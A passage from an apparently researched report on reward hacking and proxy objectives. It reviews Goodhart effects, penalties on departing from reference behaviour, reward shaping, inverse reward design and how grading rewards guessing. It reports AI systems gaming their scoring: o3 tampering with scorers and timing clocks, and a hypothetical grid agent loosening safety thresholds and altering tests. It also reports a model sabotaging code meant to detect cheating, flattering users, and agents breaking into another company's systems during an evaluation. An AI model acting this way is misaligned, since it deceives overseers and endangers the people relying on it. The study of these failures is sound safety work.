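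Laidlaw and colleagues checked their definition in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-glucose control, and on a language model trained with a learned reward. In each case, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference behaviour. Training on the proxy broke that correlation and left the true reward lower than under the reference behaviour. In the traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars move among human drivers. The true aim is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes how cars that maximise average speed might block the slip roads onto a motorway.

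### A good correlation and a bad optimum

A small example shows how misleading a correlation can be. Suppose an agent picks one action at a time. For ordinary actions, the proxy equals the true value, and both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One other action has a proxy of 10 and a true value of −10, and the agent takes it once in every 10,000 choices under the reference behaviour.

The mean of the proxy is then 0.501 and the mean true value is 0.499. The covariance is 0.073, the standard deviations are 0.304 and 0.307, and so

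r = 0.073 / (0.304 × 0.307) ≈ 0.79

Few proxies in public administration correlate this well with their goals. Yet an agent that maximises the proxy takes the bad action every time, and the true value falls from about 0.5 to −10. A tester who recorded 1,000 ordinary actions would miss the bad one nine times out of ten, and would then report a perfect correlation. Correlation can hide the problem because it averages over what usually happens, while the action that maximises a proxy is by nature unusual.

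Optimising a proxy reward harder does not make the real outcome worse straight away. Suppose the agent uses best-of-n sampling, where it draws n actions from its ordinary behaviour and carries out the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means harder optimisation.

| Draws (n) | Average proxy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 29 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
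| 100 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | −0.05 |
| 10,000 | 6.69 | −5.95 |

At first the extra draws mostly find better ordinary actions. The true value peaks at 29 draws, after which the growing chance of drawing the bad action outweighs the small remaining gains. Beyond about 460 draws the agent does worse than if it had not optimised at all. The proxy rises throughout, so its column does not show where the true value peaks.

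### Why the true reward rises before it falls

If the agent multiplies the frequency of each action by 1 + c·(P − average P), it takes high-scoring actions a little more often, and the average true value changes by exactly c × Cov(P, R). This is a gain whenever the score P and the true value R are positively correlated. The formula stops applying once c is so large that some frequencies would become negative, at about c = 2 in the example. A good correlation is therefore evidence that gentle optimisation will help, but the designer can infer very little from it about the result of optimising as hard as possible.

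*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why training on a proxy reward can raise the true reward at first and then lower it. An agent's average reward is a weighted sum of its visit counts (how often it takes each action in each state), so each reward function defines a direction in which to push those counts. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, moving freely along it also increases the true reward. But the possible visit counts form a region with flat walls. When training reaches a wall, it has to continue along the wall, and the direction that then most increases the proxy may lower the true reward.

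For example, a help desk agent might have three hours a day to close easy queries, which take one hour each, and hard ones, which take two. The proxy counts every query the agent closes, but the organisation cares only about the hard ones, so the true value is the number of those. If the agent starts idle and learns to work more, both numbers rise until it closes one query of each kind, giving a proxy of 2 and a true value of 1. The agent then has no time left, so it can raise the proxy only by replacing the hard query with two easy ones. This increases the proxy to 3 but reduces the true value to 0.

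Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping optimisation before it starts to make the real outcome worse. The designer has to supply an upper limit on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward, and a cautious limit means stopping while further optimisation would still improve the outcome.

The curve also appears in language models. In the 2022 experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a large "gold" reward model took the place of human judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts and then optimised answers against the proxies. They measured how far the optimised model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score closely followed

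gold score = d × (α − β·d)

where α and β depend on the proxy model. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with β·log d in place of β·d. Bigger proxy models, trained on more verdicts, allowed more optimisation before the fall. These models are several generations old, and the gold model was itself only a stand-in for people, so the shape of the curve is worth more today than its constants.

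Instead of stopping early, developers can penalise the agent for departing from the reference behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model learns from people's judgements, they usually subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is the KL divergence from the reference behaviour multiplied by β, a setting the developers choose. In the example with the bad action, the agent maximises the penalised reward by multiplying each action's reference frequency by e^(P/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With β = 1 the agent takes the bad action 56% of the time, and no value of β brings the average true value above about 0.51.

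Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a different measure, the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ (new frequency)² / (reference frequency) − 1

It grows much faster than the KL divergence when the agent turns to something that was rare before. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give the resulting objective as

average proxy − σ_P · √(1 − r²) · √χ²

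so the weaker the correlation, the heavier the penalty. In the example, the agent then takes the bad action less than 1% of the time and reaches an average true value of about 0.75. Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the penalty to the situations the agent reaches as well as to its choice of actions. A car that takes one wrong turning differs from the reference in a single action but spends the rest of the drive somewhere else. In their experiments this kind of penalty improved the true reward in every environment, whereas a penalty on actions alone was sometimes hard to tune.

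### How much would the designer have to specify?

Designers can usually patch a reward once they have seen how an agent exploits it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that patching will not suffice for very capable agents, because there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. They consider proxy rewards that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. In their setup, the designer fixes the proxy once, and the agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

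Their definition of catastrophe relies on two benchmarks. V₀ is the best average true reward that an agent can get by acting with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot with random settings, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. V̄ is the best average true reward from competently maximising an arbitrary reward, and Marklund and colleagues expect it to be far lower, since a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to suit it. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† somewhere between the two. They prove that a proxy can avoid catastrophe only if

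I ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here I is the information, in bits, that the proxy contains about the true reward, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the arbitrary one. The symbol p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome chosen in advance, averaged over the environments it might face. The function D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

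D(a, b) = a·log₂(a/b) + (1 − a)·log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The factor 1/p is easiest to understand in the simplest case, where all outcomes are sorted at random into 1/p boxes. Only one box will open, and the designer does not know which. The agent will take the outcome with the highest proxy value in the open box, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest in every box. The designer needs D bits for each box.

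Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If the reward depends on the number of outages and simulation tests, the agent may loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so the tests still pass. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that a safe proxy would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

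The theorem does not always give such a large number. If the threshold is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the bound is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. If V̄ + σ̄/2 is one in a trillion and p is one in a billion, the bound is about 2.4 gigabytes, which is a lot of information about human preferences but not an astronomical amount. The bound reaches terabytes per outcome only if safe outcomes are extremely rare. They may be that rare if every conceivable sequence of prompts and log entries counts as a separate outcome, but the paper's main assumption about rewards is hardest to believe when outcomes are divided that finely.

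The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict whether another is. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups, where rewards are equal within each group and independent between groups. But people also hold general preferences, such as "fewer homes without power is better", that rank a vast number of outcomes at once, across any grouping. Neither version of the theorem allows for such rules. The proof also assumes that what people want is independent of what is attainable, although people adjust their wishes to their options.

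The theorem also depends on the designer having only one chance to write the reward. Marklund and colleagues point out that it does not apply to an agent that keeps asking questions and updating its proxy. They add that developers normally stop training early and then freeze the system, which differs from releasing an unlimited maximiser of the proxy, though a frozen system might still behave like one. The result is best read as a warning about systems that very strongly optimise a fixed reward for outcomes.

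They conclude that this design requires limiting the agent's capability, and they show that a limit can bring benefits as well as prevent harm. However little information the proxy contains, some proxy and some degree of optimisation together beat V₀, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof shows that a suitable degree exists but gives no practical way to find it. A designer in the earlier example would have the same difficulty settling on 29 draws by looking only at the proxy column.

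### Evidence from current models

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems in *AI Finds A Way*, 16 of them newly documented and told by the researchers involved. In one, an agent playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to fake success. The editors argue that large models trained on internet data have not eliminated such failures and can make them worse. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs.

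METR, which measures what AI systems can do, looked for runs in which models had tampered with or exploited the scoring of programming and research tasks (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, June 2025). OpenAI's o3 did so in 39 of 128 runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. Models could often see the scoring code in the first set, which may explain much of the difference. In some runs, o3 interfered with the clock that timed its program. METR also found that models, when asked, could recognise that the user did not want such behaviour, so it is unlikely that they misunderstood the task.

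Cheating of this kind also makes measurements less reliable. METR estimates a model's task horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Most buyers would not guess from a single published figure that a scoring decision could change the result by a factor of more than 20. Cheating can now also have consequences outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

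*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved worse in unrelated situations. The researchers gave the model written material about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew it could exploit. One cheat was to end a test program early with a signal that reported success. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, the trained model tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

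Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model continued to cheat. The researchers set up the training to make hacking occur, so the experiment provides evidence about the effects of hacking but not about how often it occurs.

*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) describes the same problem in a widely used product. An update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

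The model's results looked good in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The ratings were probably a fair guide to quality among the answers that earlier versions gave. The explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company did not isolate the effect of the ratings in a published experiment.

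### Choosing between remedies

A penalty for leaving the reference is only as good as the reference. If current practice is poor, staying near it means staying poor, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed their method for settings with no high-performing reference to stay near. They keep the designer's proxy and add a learned correction g:

repaired reward = proxy + g

The procedure trains an agent on the current reward and shows people pairs of trajectories, one from this agent and one from the reference. It adjusts g to fit their preferences and then repeats. The reference can be mediocre because it only needs to provide a contrast. When the proxy already ranks a pair as people do, the method keeps g near zero. When the proxy ranks the pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward of the bad trajectory, on the assumption that most hacks come from rewards that are too high somewhere.

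The method suits the example with the bad action. Ordinary sampling would take about 10,000 actions to include the bad one, but an agent trained on the proxy takes it straight away, and a single comparison is then enough to expose it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the alternatives on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, a formula generated the preferences in these experiments, so they did not test whether people would notice subtle harms or agree with each other. The method also needs a safe environment in which the agent can misbehave, because people can only correct hacks they have seen.

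Liu and colleagues try to guard against hacks that nobody has seen. They treat the true reward as unknown, consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference behaviour, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This leads to a guaranteed minimum for the improvement over the reference:

improvement ≥ r·P̄ − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P̄²)

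where P̄ is the gain in the average proxy, and both P̄ and the improvement are in standard deviations under the reference. For an agent that always takes the bad action in the example, P̄ is 31.3 and χ² is 9,999. The formula gives −34.2 standard deviations, or a loss of 10.5, which happens to be exactly the true loss. Worst-case reasoning is not paranoid there.

This protection depends on r, though. A tester whose sample missed the bad action would estimate r = 1, and the protective term would vanish. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values in their five test environments and settled on ones from 0.3 to 0.9. They also note that Laidlaw and colleagues tuned r using the true reward, which a designer does not have.

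With their own settings, their agents had better worst-case results than those of Laidlaw and colleagues and stayed competitive on the true reward. Part of the gap arose because the earlier implementation had undertrained the network that estimates how far the agent has strayed. A variant of the method restricts the possible rewards to weighted sums of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration. It can then report which weights would lower the agent's reward most, which gives engineers a hint about where to repair the proxy. The variant did less well when the true reward depended on features missing from the list.

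It is also possible to discount a reward wherever it seems unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value μ of an action by a term that grows with uncertainty:

score = μ / (1 + λ·(α·σ_m + β·σ_h))

Here σ_m is the disagreement among several value estimates, σ_h is the disagreement among the people who rate the action, and λ, α and β set how much each one counts. In the example, the bad action's score of 10 drops below the best ordinary score only if its uncertainty term exceeds 9, which could happen for an action almost nobody has tried. But if the raters all make the same mistake, as they might with a flattering answer, there is no disagreement to lower the score. Liu and colleagues found that an ensemble of reward models, which also relies on disagreement, brought only limited improvement when they trained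 a language model.

In a small grid world where "trap" squares offer a tempting reward, Singha reports 93.6% fewer visits to the traps. Visits over the last 100 episodes fell from about 4,290 to 274, but the average reward also fell, from 166 to 1.2. Singha presents this drop as intended, because the agent was giving up the traps' deceptive reward. But reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, so an average of 1.2 suggests that the agent seldom reached it. The three human raters were simulated, so the experiment is weak evidence that the method would work with real people.

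## Why do methods for designing rewards not carry over to other AI systems?

The remedies for reward hacking all work on a written reward function. Reinforcement learning supplies one, along with several other things that designers of most AI systems lack. Because an agent's score is the sum of its rewards, an engineer can score any trajectory and determine which of two drives went better. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the average score over many trajectories ranks agents' policies. Engineers can also run a badly rewarded agent thousands of times in simulators before it can hurt anyone. Researchers describe every such task in terms of states, actions and rewards, so a theorem about rewards can apply to both a board game and a car.

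### Hints that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Rewards often come late. Most of the value of a drive comes from arriving, so it is hard for an agent to learn which of its many steering decisions helped. Designers therefore add hints, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of 19 published studies of autonomous driving. They warn that a hint can speed up learning while lowering the best result the agent can reach.

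Suppose a delivery robot starts three steps from a door and earns 2 for reaching it. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, a factor called the discount, γ. If the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards the door, going straight there earns 4.33, but stepping forward and back forever earns 5.26, so a robot that maximises its reward never delivers anything.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of hint that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

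R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential be minus the distance to the door. The first step forward now earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, and stepping back again costs 0.7. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to exactly 3 for the robot that goes straight to the door, and also for the one that steps back and forth for ever. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the reason. Each potential along the way appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave only −Φ at the starting state, provided that the potentials are bounded and the run goes on for ever. (A run that ends at the door works too, because the potential there is zero.)

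Every policy therefore gains the same amount from a given start, and the hints leave the whole ranking of policies unchanged, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement of the theorem by noting that single steps in a loop can still earn positive bonuses, but no agent can raise its total by looping. Ng and colleagues also proved, conversely, that if a hint depends only on the transition and must preserve the best behaviour in every environment, it has to take this form, apart from rescaling the reward.

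The guarantee is easy to lose. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), researchers proposed a way to convert any hint into a potential in 2015, but others showed in 2022 that the conversion could change the best behaviour. Even when the guarantee holds, it only preserves the best behaviour under the designer's original reward, even if that reward is flawed. For example, shaping the boat's points reward would teach the boat to loop in the harbour sooner.

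### A written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design starts from the assumption that the written reward may be wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environment the designer had in mind. If w̃ is the written reward and w* the intended one, they assume that

P(w̃ given w*) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the intended value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment, and β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives a probability for each possible intended reward.

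In one example, a robot must reach a target, travelling on dirt paths rather than grass where possible. The designer never thought of lava, and the training maps contain none. Any value for lava would have led to the same behaviour on those maps, so the written reward provides no evidence about what that value should be. The robot samples plausible rewards and plans for the worst of them, which leads it around the lava. In simulations, robots of this kind entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The same caution would also make them avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

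The method needs a lot of information. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the robot must know in advance, including the training environment, the rewards the designer could have chosen, and how an agent would behave under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the intended reward, or something close to it, must be among the candidates. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by asking for a separate reward for each environment and combining them as evidence of the intended reward, but a person still has to write each one.

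### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms observe someone performing a task well and look for a reward that would explain the behaviour, so nobody has to write one. Shen and colleagues noted that many rewards explain the same examples of safe driving.

Suppose a driver always takes a 12-minute ring road instead of an 8-minute street past a school. A reward of −1 per minute, with a further penalty c for using the school street, is consistent with this choice for any c above 4. So is a reward of zero for everything, because all routes are then equally good. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying a reward by a positive number, or shaping it with a potential, leaves the best behaviour the same in every environment.

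Other explanations lead to different driving as soon as conditions change:

| Why the driver avoids the street | What a car should do at night, when the school is empty |
|---|---|
| Fear of hitting a child | Take the school street |
| Dislike of its speed bumps | Take the ring road |
| A mistaken belief that the street is closed | Take the school street, by day as well |

The recorded drives look the same whether the driver avoids the school street because of his mistaken belief or because he dislikes it. If an algorithm assumes that he is competent, it will infer a dislike. An algorithm that allows for errors must be told which errors to expect, because any behaviour fits some combination of wishes and mistakes. The drives would even fit a driver who loves the street and always does the opposite of what he wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient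 to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that preferring simpler explanations does not solve this problem. Somebody has to add information from outside the data, for instance by asking the driver.

### An objective that nobody writes down

Most AI systems have no single formula that expresses their purpose. A classifier's effective objective results from its label, its loss function, its training data, the threshold at which a prediction triggers an action, and any product rules that override the model. Different people often choose these at different times, and nobody writes down the combined objective.

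Some of these choices look purely technical. Suppose a car brakes whenever its detector puts the probability p of a pedestrian ahead above 10%. Braking is worthwhile if

p × (cost of missing a pedestrian) > (1 − p) × (cost of braking for nothing)

so a threshold of 10% is right only if missing a pedestrian is nine times as bad as a needless stop. Few people would defend that ratio if they saw it on paper. An engineer who raises the threshold to reduce complaints about jerky rides makes the ratio smaller still, and the loss function stays exactly as it was.

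Potential-based shaping does not carry over because its hints cancel only along a trajectory, while a loss scores each prediction separately. The only added term guaranteed to leave the best prediction unchanged under any loss is one that ignores the prediction, so it gives no guidance. The penalties that engineers add to losses, such as those on large weights or large scores, are useful because they change which model is best.

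Inverse reward design fails for a different reason. The robot's designer chose a reward for the behaviour it produced, so the choice is evidence of what the designer wanted. Developers of other AI systems mostly choose log-loss or squared error because they are convenient to compute and have well-known statistical properties. A team building a cancer detector and a team sorting holiday photographs may both pick log-loss, so an observer can infer almost nothing about either team's goal from that choice.

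Inverse reinforcement learning needs examples of someone pursuing the goal. Records from an ordinary product mostly show how people reacted to what the product offered them. The labels in those records may also be only a proxy for the goal, as when a health service records spending but cares about patients' need.

A reinforcement learning agent can, in principle, learn that an early action causes harm later in the same trajectory. But a standard loss scores each output separately, so it cannot account for effects that build up over many outputs or fall on people who never used the system. There is seldom a simulator that could reveal such effects in advance.

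### Driving in modules

Many self-driving systems use a perception module to find other road users, a prediction module to forecast where they will go, and a planning module to choose the car's path. Engineers may give each module its own objective, none of which includes the overall goal of a safe drive. For example, they may train perception with log-loss on labelled images, train prediction on the distance between forecast and actual positions, and give the planner a cost function that combines clearance, comfort and progress.

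Each module can do well by its own measure while the car drives badly. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb has a 90% chance of staying there and a 10% chance of stepping two metres into the road. If the prediction module has to give a single position, a forecast 0.2 metres into the road minimises expected squared error, and a forecast at the kerb minimises expected absolute error. A planner that relies on either forecast may drive past without slowing, which is reasonable given its input. A forecast that lists both possibilities with their probabilities is better, but somebody must still decide how much a 10% chance should slow the car, because the prediction loss doesn't determine that.

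Shen and colleagues recommend testing each module separately, which helps to locate a fault but does not show how errors combine. They say that engineers have reasonable tools for tracing how measurement error in a distance sensor affects the planned path. The researchers know of no equivalent for labels. If annotators disagreed about some traffic images, nobody can yet say how a given level of disagreement affects a car trained on those images.

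The robot experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to the same difficulty. Their method worked well when the reward was a simple function of the raw sensor readings, but much worse when a separately trained classifier first sorted the terrain into dirt, grass and target. The method infers the intended reward from the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. Because the robot planned that behaviour on terrain the classifier had already sorted, it was harder to find a reward that fitted the behaviour and to judge how uncertain that reward was. Modular self-driving cars have a similar structure, since the perception system labels the scene before the planner scores a path.

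Training the car's whole driving system as one network would give it a single loss. But if that loss measures how closely the car imitates human drivers, safety is still not an explicit objective, and the loss rewards copying the drivers' mistakes.

### Completing other people's emails

An email assistant that suggests the next few words has a modest policy goal, which is to help people say what they mean with less effort. Its effective objective has at least five parts:

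| Part | In an email assistant |
|---|---|
| Label | The word that somebody actually typed next |
| Loss | Log-loss on that word |
| Data | Whose old emails the model learns from |
| Threshold | How confident the model must be before a suggestion appears |
| Product rule | What the assistant must never suggest |

Developers can use product rules to correct problems that a model's training loss cannot. Reuters reported in November 2018 that Google had barred Gmail's Smart Compose from suggesting gendered pronouns. When a researcher typed that he was meeting an investor, Smart Compose had suggested a follow-up question that referred to the investor as "him". The model had learned the word from the emails it was trained on, so "him" may have been a good next-word prediction.

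After release, developers can also track the acceptance rate, which is the share of suggestions that people accept. It is a natural proxy, but it counts every accepted suggestion equally, whether the suggestion matched what the person was about to write, was close enough, or changed their mind.

Experiments suggest the difference matters. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020), Kenneth Arnold, Krysta Chauncey and Krzysztof Gajos asked people to write captions for images. Captions written with predictive text suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words the system had not predicted. This also makes the loss a less reliable measure, because the model's predictions look better when people write more predictably.

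In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to favour one side. Their texts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers in a later attitude survey. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) compared 118 people in India and the United States. AI writing suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles of writing and saved the American participants more effort than the Indian ones.

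These tasks show that a suggestion can change the message it is supposed to help with. Log-loss and acceptance rate would not reveal this, since both could improve while it happened. The researchers set short tasks, so the results do not show how long a change of opinion lasts or how strong the effect is in people's own emails.

### When guessing beats silence

Grading rules can be part of the effective objective even if they are not in the training code. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to help explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state confidently.

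They begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. A model that generated only valid statements could also be used to tell valid statements from invalid ones, so generating must be at least as hard as classifying. They derive a rough bound:

rate of generated errors ≳ 2 × rate of errors in telling valid from invalid

Classification must fail when facts follow no pattern. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

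Later training is supposed to correct this, and here the grading rules matter. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, and silence is worth nothing. If a wrong answer costs L points, an answer with probability c of being right is worth c − L × (1 − c), which is positive only if

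c > L / (1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above | Value of a 10% guess | Value of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models, so the grading rule influences the product even if no training step uses it directly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a journal version of this work, gives an example. On a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although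 it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by declining to answer.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proposes that the main benchmarks state the penalty for wrong answers in each question, since developers can ignore a separate test for hallucination. The paper tests this on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models of late 2025. As a simple safeguard, each model answered twice and declined if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised every score, with Gemini 3 Pro rising from 0.46 to 0.55. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

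Some researchers think better grading cannot eliminate hallucination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) cites theoretical work describing hallucination as a structural limitation, and Kalai and Vempala (2023) argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that good text predictors should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. The two positions are compatible because the older result concerns models that predict text well. A model that declines whenever it is unsure avoids falsehoods by answering fewer questions, but it no longer reproduces the text it learned from.

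Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stated penalties also have practical limits. People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it must be. A single penalty also treats all errors alike, although inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how many people a lift can carry. The experiment shows that a grading rule can favour or discourage a safeguard, but not that grading rules caused today's hallucinations.

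### Does reinforcement learning make it a reward problem after all?

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models, so it is tempting to conclude that the tools of reward design apply to them too. The penalty for a wrong answer can simply become a reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) goes a step further and combines many thresholds into one reward for a model that states its confidence c. In one simple case of its formula, the model receives c − c²/2 if it is right and −c²/2 if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is q, its average reward is

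q·c − c²/2

which is highest when c = q. The model cannot gain by overstating or understating its confidence. The paper proves that its rewards are "non-hackable" in a related, formally defined sense. For questions with answers that a computer can check, this is real progress.

The first attempt to train a model on stated thresholds failed because the model learned to behave in much the same way whatever threshold the user gave. One explanation was that a single model could not serve every attitude to risk. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found a simpler cause. The training algorithm has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1 the rewards are 1 and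 −1, and with a penalty of 9 they are 1 and −9. After the division, both pairs become +1 and −1, so a routine step removes the difference between the penalties even though the designers wrote the right reward.

He and colleagues dropped the division and scaled down the largest penalties to keep training stable. As the required accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions a small model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the required accuracy, though on average it still missed the 90% target. This result weakens the claim that one model cannot adjust to different accuracy requirements. It also shows that, even in reinforcement learning, the written reward is only part of the effective objective.

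Many tasks have no answer that a computer can check, so developers use a learned reward, which is itself a proxy. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that if this reward favours long and confident answers over accurate ones, training will push the model towards detailed fabrications. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes an ambiguity that more ratings of the same kind may not remove. People who compared short clips of a video game preferred those in which the player approached a key, which meant climbing a ladder. The usual method assumes that people judge only what happens within a clip, so it attached the reward to the ladder itself, and the trained agent climbed to the top and stayed there.

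Reinforcement learning turns part of the problem of matching objectives to policy goals into reward design, mainly the part where someone can check each answer. It does not determine how sure a model should be before it answers a question about a medicine, or whose emails it should learn to imitate. Rewarding an email writing tool for helping people say what they mean would require a record of what they meant before they saw its suggestion, which email services normally don't have.

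## What goes wrong when a system predicts a stand-in for the outcome that matters?

Developers who have no record of the outcome that matters often have a record of something close to it, and they can train a model to predict that instead. A health service cannot look up how much care each patient will need next year, but it can look up what earlier patients cost. Call the outcome the organisation cares about Y, the recorded outcome Y′, and the information the model has about a person X. A model trained with squared error then approaches

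E[Y′ | X]

which is the average recorded outcome among people with the same X. Y appears nowhere in the formula.

Suppose two patients are equally ill and each needs care worth $10,000. One lives near a clinic and gets 90% of that care, while the other has no car and gets 70%. A model that uses cost as a stand-in for need, and predicts cost accurately, gives $9,000 and $7,000, so it ranks the first patient as needier. More data would not change the ranking, and an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the error, because the test data also record costs rather than need.

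### Predicting cost to find need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found this problem in software that American health systems and insurers used to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind were applied to about 200 million people a year in the United States. Outside researchers can rarely examine how commercial systems work, but this team had the software's inputs, scores and objective, as well as the patients' later health records.

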